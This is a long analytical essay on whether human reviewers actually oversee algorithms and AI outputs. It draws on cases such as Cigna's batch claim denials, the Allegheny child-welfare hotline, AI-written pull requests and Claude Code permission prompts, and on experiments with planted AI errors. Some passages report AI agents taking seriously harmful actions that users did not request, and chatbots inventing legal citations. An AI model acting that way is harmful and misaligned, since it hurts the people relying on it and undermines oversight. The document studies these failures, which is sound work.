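An agency that has never measured its reviewers' performance doesn't know whether they oversee an algorithm effectively. Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would require agencies to find out before using one. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it effectively and that it improves their decisions. The agency would then publish the justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

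The proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place, but a single test before launch would probably make reviewers look more careful than they are. They would know they were being tested and could become less careful afterwards, as happened with hand hygiene, so agencies would need to repeat the measurement. An agency that writes its own justification also has a motive to produce the kind of ceremonial document Meyer and Rowan describe, though publication would let critics challenge it. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants. Where that is so, delaying approval leaves people with worse decisions.

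### The person who takes the blame

In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut the cooling water. They received much of the blame despite the misleading light.

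A 2018 crash in Arizona partly fits her argument. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police had found that a television programme was streaming on her phone, so she shared the blame. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

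The newer rules don't make the reviewer legally liable in this way. SB 947 penalises the employer, and the AI Act provides for fines on the companies that build or use the system. This weakens the claim that mandatory review lets organisations escape responsibility, at least in law. A manager can still discipline the reviewer whose name is on the decision, and a reviewer who had too little time to check it may struggle to defend herself.

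### The case for keeping review mandatory

Defenders of these rules can justify them without showing that reviewers catch most errors, because a named person who must justify a decision gives a court or an angry applicant somebody to question. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also points out in *SB 947* (2026) that automated systems make decisions at a speed and scale far beyond people's, and that relying on them for life-changing decisions can be hazardous. The argument is sound, but scale also makes review harder, since more decisions require more reviewers.

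A right to contest a decision avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 benefit claims, 200 of them wrongly. Someone who reviews every refusal finds an error in at most one file in fifty. If half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and so do 5% of the others, the reviewer gets only 590 files, of which 100, or 17%, contain an error, and each claimant tells her where to look. Britain's reform relies heavily on appeals of this kind. However, the other 100 wrongly refused people never appeal, and appeals don't expose wrongly granted claims, because the people who got the money won't complain.

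People also need information to appeal. Uber drivers used their right of access to personal data in their legal fight. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a European Trade Union Institute study arguing that the proposed GDPR amendments would weaken workers' data rights. If drivers cannot see the data behind a decision, a right to human intervention is much less useful to them. Legislators similarly narrowed data rights in SB 947 when they replaced an employee's right to a copy of the data with a right to a description of it.

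Even a weak reviewer can make good use of the power to stop a system. If she catches only one error in ten and a software update suddenly causes 300 errors, she is almost certain to notice some of them, as long as her misses are unrelated. A few strange cases in a week may be enough for her to ask that the system be stopped. But if the update produces errors that look plausible, she may miss all 300. Green's criticism covers only judgments on individual outputs, so it would mostly not apply to a rule that let staff stop a whole system.

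Defenders also present review as one safeguard among several. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that people working in AI governance think oversight was never meant to be a "catchall". This fits the AI Act well, because Article 14 sits alongside separate duties on risk management, data quality, accuracy and record-keeping, and a provider must meet all of them however good the reviewer is. It fits Article 22 of the GDPR poorly, because adding a meaningful reviewer releases the organisation from that article's restriction. An organisation that can pass off a token reviewer as a real one therefore avoids the other protections as well.

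## What records show about people approving automated outputs

Organisations that require a person to approve a system's outputs usually log each approval, so the approval rate is often the easiest figure for them to produce. A high rate fits a careful reviewer of an accurate system as well as an idle one, because it depends on the base rate of errors (b), the reviewer's detection rate (d) and the share of correct outputs that she wrongly rejects (f):

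approval rate = 1 − bd − (1 − b)f.

A reviewer who approves 97% of outputs may be catching every error or missing most of them. If the system is wrong 3% of the time and she rejects exactly those outputs, no errors get through. If it is wrong 30% of the time and she rejects only a tenth of the errors, 27% of all outputs are errors she approved.

Other records can help tell these reviewers apart. A very short time spent on a case can rule out a real review, since nobody reads a medical file in two seconds, but a long time doesn't prove that one took place. Reversals on appeal reveal some errors that reviewers missed. If 5% of people appeal and half of them rightly win, at least 2.5% of the decisions were wrong, but the error rate among the decisions that nobody appealed remains unknown. The most direct evidence is how reviewers treat outputs that somebody else knows to be wrong, as with seeded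 errors.

### Job centres and police stations

In 2014, Poland introduced a scoring system in its job centres that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. The system used 24 pieces of information about each person, some from registration and the rest from a computer-based interview. About two thirds of people went into the second group, which got most of the resources, and about a third into the last, to which job centres offered little.

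The ministry had presented the score as advice, and clerks could reject it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that they rejected it in just under 1% of cases. Most lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

An accurate system could also produce a 99% acceptance rate, but that explanation is unlikely here. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Even a correct category is no help when there is no money for the programmes it opens up, but the clerks' acceptance can hardly have been an endorsement.

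*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that the unemployed had no right to appeal against their category, so there is no reversal rate to compare with the acceptance rate. The acceptance rate may also include cases where the clerk disagreed with the result. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes clerks who treated the computer's result as final, others who used it as one part of a broader assessment, and others who adjusted the profile to what the person wanted. A clerk could have adjusted the profile by selecting another answer from the interview's fixed lists, which would change the score without any record of a rejection.

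In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The state audit office also found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Poland abolished the system in 2019 for these reasons, not because of the clerks' review. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) later identified four influences on how well the clerks could oversee the system: policy, organisation, professionalism and the technology itself. Earlier research had focused on the mental habits that lead people to rely too much on machines.

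Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. An officer answers a set questionnaire, and the software gives a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. An outside audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the 95% includes cases where they thought it was too high but had to accept it.

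The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 killings of women found that VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. The scores therefore missed many women in great danger, and officers usually did not correct them. The review doesn't show how many of those women an attentive officer could have identified. Most women in the system have low scores, so many killings would come from that group even if the scores were sensible. In January 2025 Spain introduced a second version of VioGén without the lowest risk level, but officers' role in checking its output stayed the same.

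### Denials signed in batches

In the Polish and Spanish cases, nobody published how long the reviewers took. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained such figures for Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna used a list called PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis) of the tests it would accept for each illness. A computer flagged claims that didn't match, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds for each.

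At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Three doctors signed most of the denials, and one of them signed 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to do 50 claims. According to former employees, the doctors did not see the patients' records.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, that its doctors did not reject claims without examining them, and that no patient was refused care, because the reviews came after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Alan Muney, the doctor who helped create PXDX, said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would be inefficient. If the list was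 medically sound, most of the denials may have been correct. The records that ProPublica saw don't show how many were wrong.

The doctors couldn't have caught the exceptions, though, and reviewing the claims in the usual way would have cost Cigna more than denying them saved. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In the effort models, reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, but here the company did that for them. It also sent each doctor a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

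Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. One who did was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna had refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. On his first appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no documented deficiency before the test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. A count of reversals by Cigna's own doctors would not have included this error. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna members later brought a class action in California, claiming that the company had broken a state rule requiring insurers to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively.

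### A hotline where staff often disagreed

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence that the other cases lack, because its software accidentally displayed wrong scores. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child neglect or mistreatment. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records from several public services. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the screen marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

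A fault corrupted some of the inputs, often by returning zeros from the county's databases, so some cases displayed a miscalculated score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions in 11,802 cases.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked mandatory and declined the rest, despite the extra step. They investigated 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They were much better at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Among the children investigated, social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. This suggests that the workers had picked out families who needed help,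 and had not simply agreed with a score they couldn't see.

The workers did take the tool into account. After it arrived, the share of cases investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those that deserved the mandatory label, but stayed at around 45% overall.

The evidence that workers corrected errors is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, and outside the highest scores they didn't clearly correct overestimates. An unnecessary investigation can harm a family, but a worker who declines a case may have to answer for a child's injury, so she has more reason to correct a low score than a high one. "Wrong" here means different from what the model should have calculated, which is not the same as wrong about the child. Most of the errors were small, and it is unclear from the study whether workers noticed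 bad scores or formed their own view from the phone call and paid little attention to the score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' performance. The workers could still hear the caller's account, and they had the access and time to look up the original records, which were often correct when the tool's inputs weren't. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well, but they can't tell from their data, which end in December 2017.

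### Twice as many changes to check

Generative AI can give reviewers far more work to check. Software companies are a good place to observe this, because their systems record every comment and approval. Programmers propose each change to a shared program in a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before merging it.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of the increase. The paper's main estimate is that it raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. By the end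 of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

The number of developers had also grown, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half still got an approval without comment. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

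These percentages understate the growth in unchecked code. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 at the end. The number that drew a human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, so reviewers did more work in total, but the number that no human reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had a fairly fixed amount of attention, and nearly all the extra pull requests went through without it.

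Yet the usual signs of bad code did not get worse. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell a little. Developers were hardly more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The company may have lost little if many of the old human reviews caught few defects and the automated reviewers caught as many. Human reviewers also had not neglected AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones were as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

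On the other reading, the measures couldn't have detected the damage. The merge rate will stay high if reviewers become more lenient. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices a serious problem, and they may patch a smaller one instead. At the company's April 2026 level of AI use, He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer had risen 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones, and they had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain. They claim only that there is no evidence of a sudden drop in quality.

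The records support the first reading only weakly because they don't include an estimate of how many defects reviewers caught before or after the change. The company could get one by planting known errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch. The records do show that a required or customary human check can shrink this much without any change in the company's headline figures.

Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators",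 the developers who rely most heavily on automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30%. This group therefore already had less review than others before the tools arrived. Part of the fall came from changes in which projects were active, because the median rate was 40% among projects active throughout.

Two 2026 studies of open-source projects appear to disagree about how much review AI-written code gets. *On Autopilot?* found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than human ones, although all five agents' requests were merged faster on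 average. Both findings could be true if a minority of AI-written requests start long discussions and most get none. Comment counts are also good evidence of human attention only if they exclude automated reviewers, which wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### Permission prompts

AI coding agents can ask for approval during their work, before they run a command or change a file, as well as afterward through a pull request. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

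According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic's data showed at that stage that users approved 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes such a high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone isn't enough to show that. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users reject 3%, probably often because they want the agent to do something else, and nobody can tell from the total whether they reject the dangerous commands.

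Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Since users of the same product often object to plans, the low rejection rate for commands can't be due to users who never object to anything. Plans come up much less often than commands, and they are easier to judge because the user knows what she wanted done. But a user may reject a plan only because she prefers a different approach, so neither the 39% rate for plans nor the 3% rate for commands measures how often users detect problems.

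Many users had also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, often one broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks. The 97% excludes the commands these settings let through, so it overstates how much human review takes place. These settings are workarounds in the ordinary sense, although the product offers them.

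Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Of those in which users approved commands themselves, 6.3% contained an action that an AI model graded as seriously harmful and that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure was 2.4% in "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each command and blocks the risky ones. These are shares of flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, so they can't be read as rates for all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

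Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour the result, since users get more work done when the agent doesn't stop to ask. It made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans from August 2026, and advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company also ran an experiment with paid testers to see whether people notice a dangerous command.

### Signed filings and published reports

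A lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries into its contents. Since 2023, courts have repeatedly found that signed filings cited cases invented by chatbots. A public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions about AI-invented material by the end of 2025.

The orders in these cases describe in unusual detail how the check failed. In May 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling a dispute over evidence in *Lacey v. State Farm*, ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. A lawyer at one firm had used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to the other firm, which used it in the brief. Wilner found that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. When he asked about those two, the lawyers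 filed a corrected brief that still contained other AI errors. Wilner wrote that the invented authorities had persuaded him, or at least interested him, until he looked them up.

In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, reprimanded three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow and removed them from the case. One partner had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, against the firm's policy. The other two lawyers, whose names were also on the motions, hadn't checked them either. Several qualified people could have caught the errors, but each could assume that someone else had checked, as the crews handling the missiles at Minot did.

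When people don't look up a citation, the reason is more likely that a list in the usual format looks like something a colleague has already verified than that they lack time. Until recently, someone who cited a case had nearly always at least seen it, so a reader could safely skip checking that it existed. AI-written text looks the same, but the person using it may never have seen the cases it cites.

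Consultancies have made similar mistakes in reports they published or sold. Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government, after an academic found references to work that didn't exist. *The human in the loop* (Hobson, 2026), a commentary on such failures, also describes fake citations in a Deloitte report for a Canadian province. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York court for a filing that misquoted the bankruptcy code.

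The following month, the Canadian arm of EY withdrew a study of fraud in loyalty schemes that it had used to market its services. Researchers at GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had found that more than half of the footnotes were fabricated, broken or misattributed. One footnote cited a McKinsey report that apparently never existed. The study also gave the same figure, $200 billion, for the size of the loyalty market and the value of unclaimed points. EY said that it takes the accuracy of its publications seriously and is committed to responsible use of AI across the organisation. Hobson notes that the firm had publicised the growth of its AI revenue, and suspects that targets for adopting AI reduce checking. That is plausible, but people outside the firm can't test it because EY's statement doesn't cover who reviewed the study or how long they had.

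Like accident inquiries, these incidents can't show how often review fails. The discovered errors are also mostly of a kind that is easy to check. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up every citation, and a search quickly reveals that a case doesn't exist. A brief that cites a real case but subtly misstates its reasoning is much less likely to end up in a database, and a consultancy report that no academic reads closely may never be checked.

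### Volume, time and authority

Reviewers did best in Allegheny County and worst at Cigna, where they could not have examined the cases at all. Their working conditions differed in several ways.

| Case | Volume and time | Power to disagree | Evidence about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Too little time to consider cases in detail | Allowed, but clerks feared supervisors | None, since people could not appeal |
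| Spanish police | Not published | Could raise the risk level but not lower it | Killings of women with low scores |
| Cigna | 1.2 seconds per denial | Formal authority, but no patient file | One reversal by an outside reviewer |
| Allegheny hotline | Time to consult the records | Supervisor's approval needed to decline the highest scores | Less agreement with wrong scores |
| Software company | Load per reviewer doubled | Colleagues could refuse to merge | Merge and revert rates only |
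| Claude Code prompts | Dozens or hundreds of decisions a day | Complete | Harm in flagged sessions |

Reviewers' formal authority to refuse is a poor guide to whether review works. Cigna's doctors and Claude Code's users could refuse anything, while Allegheny's hotline workers needed permission to decline the highest-scoring cases and still declined a third of those marked mandatory. Whether reviewers could safely disagree mattered more. A consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* says that nobody will object to an AI output if objecting brings a penalty, and the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors supports his claim. In Allegheny, the required approval may even have helped, because although it took the worker some effort, it meant that she shared responsibility for the decision with her supervisor.

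Allegheny's hotline workers clearly had more time per case than the reviewers at Cigna and in Poland, but time alone isn't enough, because the lawyers had plenty and still didn't check the chatbot's citations. The hotline workers also had information that didn't depend on the score, and they had to consult it because taking the call was part of their job. Cigna's doctors had only the computer's result, and the lawyers had the citations and saw no reason to open anything else. Independent double-checks differ from primed ones in the same way.

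The effect of volume is clearest at the software company, because it is the only case with records from before and after volume increased. Reviewers there kept writing about the same number of comments while their load doubled. An organisation in that position can hire more reviewers, produce less or decide openly which items go unreviewed. Otherwise, its reviewers will make that decision themselves by approving some items without comment.

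These are only six cases, and the people who kept the records chose what to record. The cases also differ in the consequences of a mistake, which are central to incentive models. A hotline worker who misses an endangered child faces a serious consequence, while Cigna saved money whenever a wrongly denied patient paid the bill. Comparing the cases can't separate the effect of those consequences from the effects of time and information.

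More organisations could produce evidence like Allegheny's from records they already hold. Any software fault that distorts a system's outputs for a few weeks creates a set of known errors, and the approval log shows what reviewers did with them. The county disclosed its fault and let outside researchers use the data. An organisation that quietly corrects the fault and deletes the wrong outputs can't find out whether its reviewers noticed.

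## Experiments with reviewers of faulty AI outputs

Allegheny County could measure how its hotline workers handled wrong scores only because a software fault produced some. Researchers can get similar evidence by planting errors in AI outputs.

### Doctors editing drafted replies

Many American doctors now answer patients' online messages by editing AI-drafted replies. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 such drafts. Four contained serious errors. One misspelt a drug's name, one gave out-of-date advice on Covid vaccination, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

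In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. Five flagged the problem with the reply about a sick child. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

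Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, roughly a fifth or more must have edited a draft without correcting the error. A clinic that counted edits as proof of review would therefore overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the simulation can't show how often they would have made the same mistakes alone. They might have given out-of-date vaccine advice anyway. It seems much less likely that three quarters of them would have diagnosed the child's symptoms as a stomach bug on their own.

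### Wrong suggestions on medical images

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a score for how suspicious each image looked. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

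Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so these drops exaggerate how much worse they did than they would have without AI. But even the very experienced group scored more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly.

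Experience gave readers more protection from AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers rated 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with these false marks as normal without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, apparently by three people.

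Training may matter outside medicine too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that participants from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than members of the public. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and AI can reduce this bias, though people who get into a military academy also differ from the public in other ways.

Warnings about AI errors have had mixed results. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced the bias people picked up from an AI, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

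### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether reviewers scrutinise a more accurate AI less, as the effort models predict. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew which applicants were good enough.

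One group had no AI. The other groups got recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their AI was. Every recruiter earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice. The main results cover the other 32 and include only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, and those with the 85% AI spent about 19. The models also predict that recruiters with no AI would work hardest, but those recruiters spent only 20 seconds. The worse AI therefore seems to have made recruiters work harder than they would have without AI, perhaps because those who expected mistakes stopped to compare each recommendation with the file. Their clicks didn't clearly show that they opened more of the file.

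The effect on accuracy is weaker than the paper's headline suggests. Recruiters made the right decision 72% of the time without AI, about 74% with the 85%-accurate AI, and about 75% with the 75%-accurate AI. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. The worse AI had a clearer advantage only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and even that result was borderline.

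Recruiters also lost accuracy by rejecting correct recommendations. A recruiter who accepted everything the better AI recommended would have been right 85% of the time, about 11 points more than the recruiters achieved, so they must have rejected more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

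*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. An organisation can therefore lose accuracy when reviewers override the AI unnecessarily, as well as when they miss its errors.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

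Most human review of AI outputs resembles a primed double-check, because the reviewer sees the system's output first. An alternative is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the output.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 Spanish adults to judge three mock criminal cases. For each case, they read witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. An invented AI system also gave a verdict, which was correct in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict, and the others saw the verdict first.

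In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's wrong verdict gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the verdict and could confirm or change their answer. After that, 43% of them had the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance.

Of the 74 people who had judged first, only ten ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 gave the right answer and 32 settled on "medium". At least 17 of the 74 abandoned a correct judgement. An organisation that counted only full agreement with the AI's mistake would conclude that these reviewers had resisted it well, although 42 of them ended up without the right answer.

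Other experiments found more benefit in judging before seeing the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and chose a replacement. When the AI was wrong, people who had chosen first did better and agreed with it less often, but they still followed some of its errors. In an experiment by Yiling Chen and Ben Green, the critic of human-oversight rules, people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made their own estimate first and revised it after seeing the algorithm's.

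Seeing the AI's answer first therefore does harm when the answer is wrong, but recording a judgement beforehand protects people only partly. It also requires the reviewer to do the whole task herself, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. In Buçinca's experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on the AI.

### Selective adherence

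Reviewers may also accept some errors more readily than others. In another experiment by Green and Chen, people were more likely to follow an algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Accepting advice more readily when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people are more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the first, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result, but people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

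The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from members of the public, and it is uncertain whether officials would show it without a recent scandal.

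The finding about automation bias is that participants deferred to the algorithm no more than to an expert. They may still have accepted its advice without checking it carefully.

Selective adherence can make a system's results less fair after review than before. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rates 100 people from each of two groups as high risk. If reviewers correct 50 of the errors about the first group and 30 about the second, 50 errors remain in the first and 70 in the second. The reviewers have reduced total errors but created a disparity that the algorithm didn't have.

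### Bonuses and the cost of disagreeing

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), tested several ways of getting reviewers to check more carefully. The researchers recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and based the errors on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. Each person checked ten figures. The first three were either all correct or all wrong. Only the other seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

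Half of the workers could win a 75 pence bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, but a worker with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence from it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of larger rewards.

The errors workers missed suggest a limit to what any bonus could do. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions count. A bonus may persuade a reviewer to look for longer, but it won't help her recognise a mistake she doesn't understand. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat had more scope to help, because auditors there knew how to take samples but often hadn't been taking them.

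Beck and colleagues also required a random half of the workers to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the others' (68% compared with 66%).

Ordinary review forms often let a reviewer approve with one click but ask for a reason when she refuses. This discourages refusals, which can raise her overall accuracy when errors are rare, even though she catches fewer of them. Asking for reasons might work better if approvals needed them too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they are socially accountable for their decisions, but none of these experiments compared the two kinds of form.

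The workers' attitudes to AI and automation, which 1,230 of them had reported in a survey a week before the task, predicted their accuracy better than their demographics did. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Seeing three wrong figures at the start made no clear difference, so a general distrust of AI seems to have mattered more than a bad first impression.

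But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours suspicious reviewers. They would lose much of this advantage with an accurate system. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters tended to rely on their own judgement. They did better than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was 75% accurate, but worse when it was nearly perfect.

Beck and colleagues also found that workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so a manager couldn't have used these times to tell which errors the workers had noticed.

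### Explanations and agents

AI agents are harder to review, because the user may have to check a long series of actions as well as the final answer. Many agents show a record of their steps for this purpose. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first studied how 12 employees of a large technology company used such records while an agent did tasks on the web.

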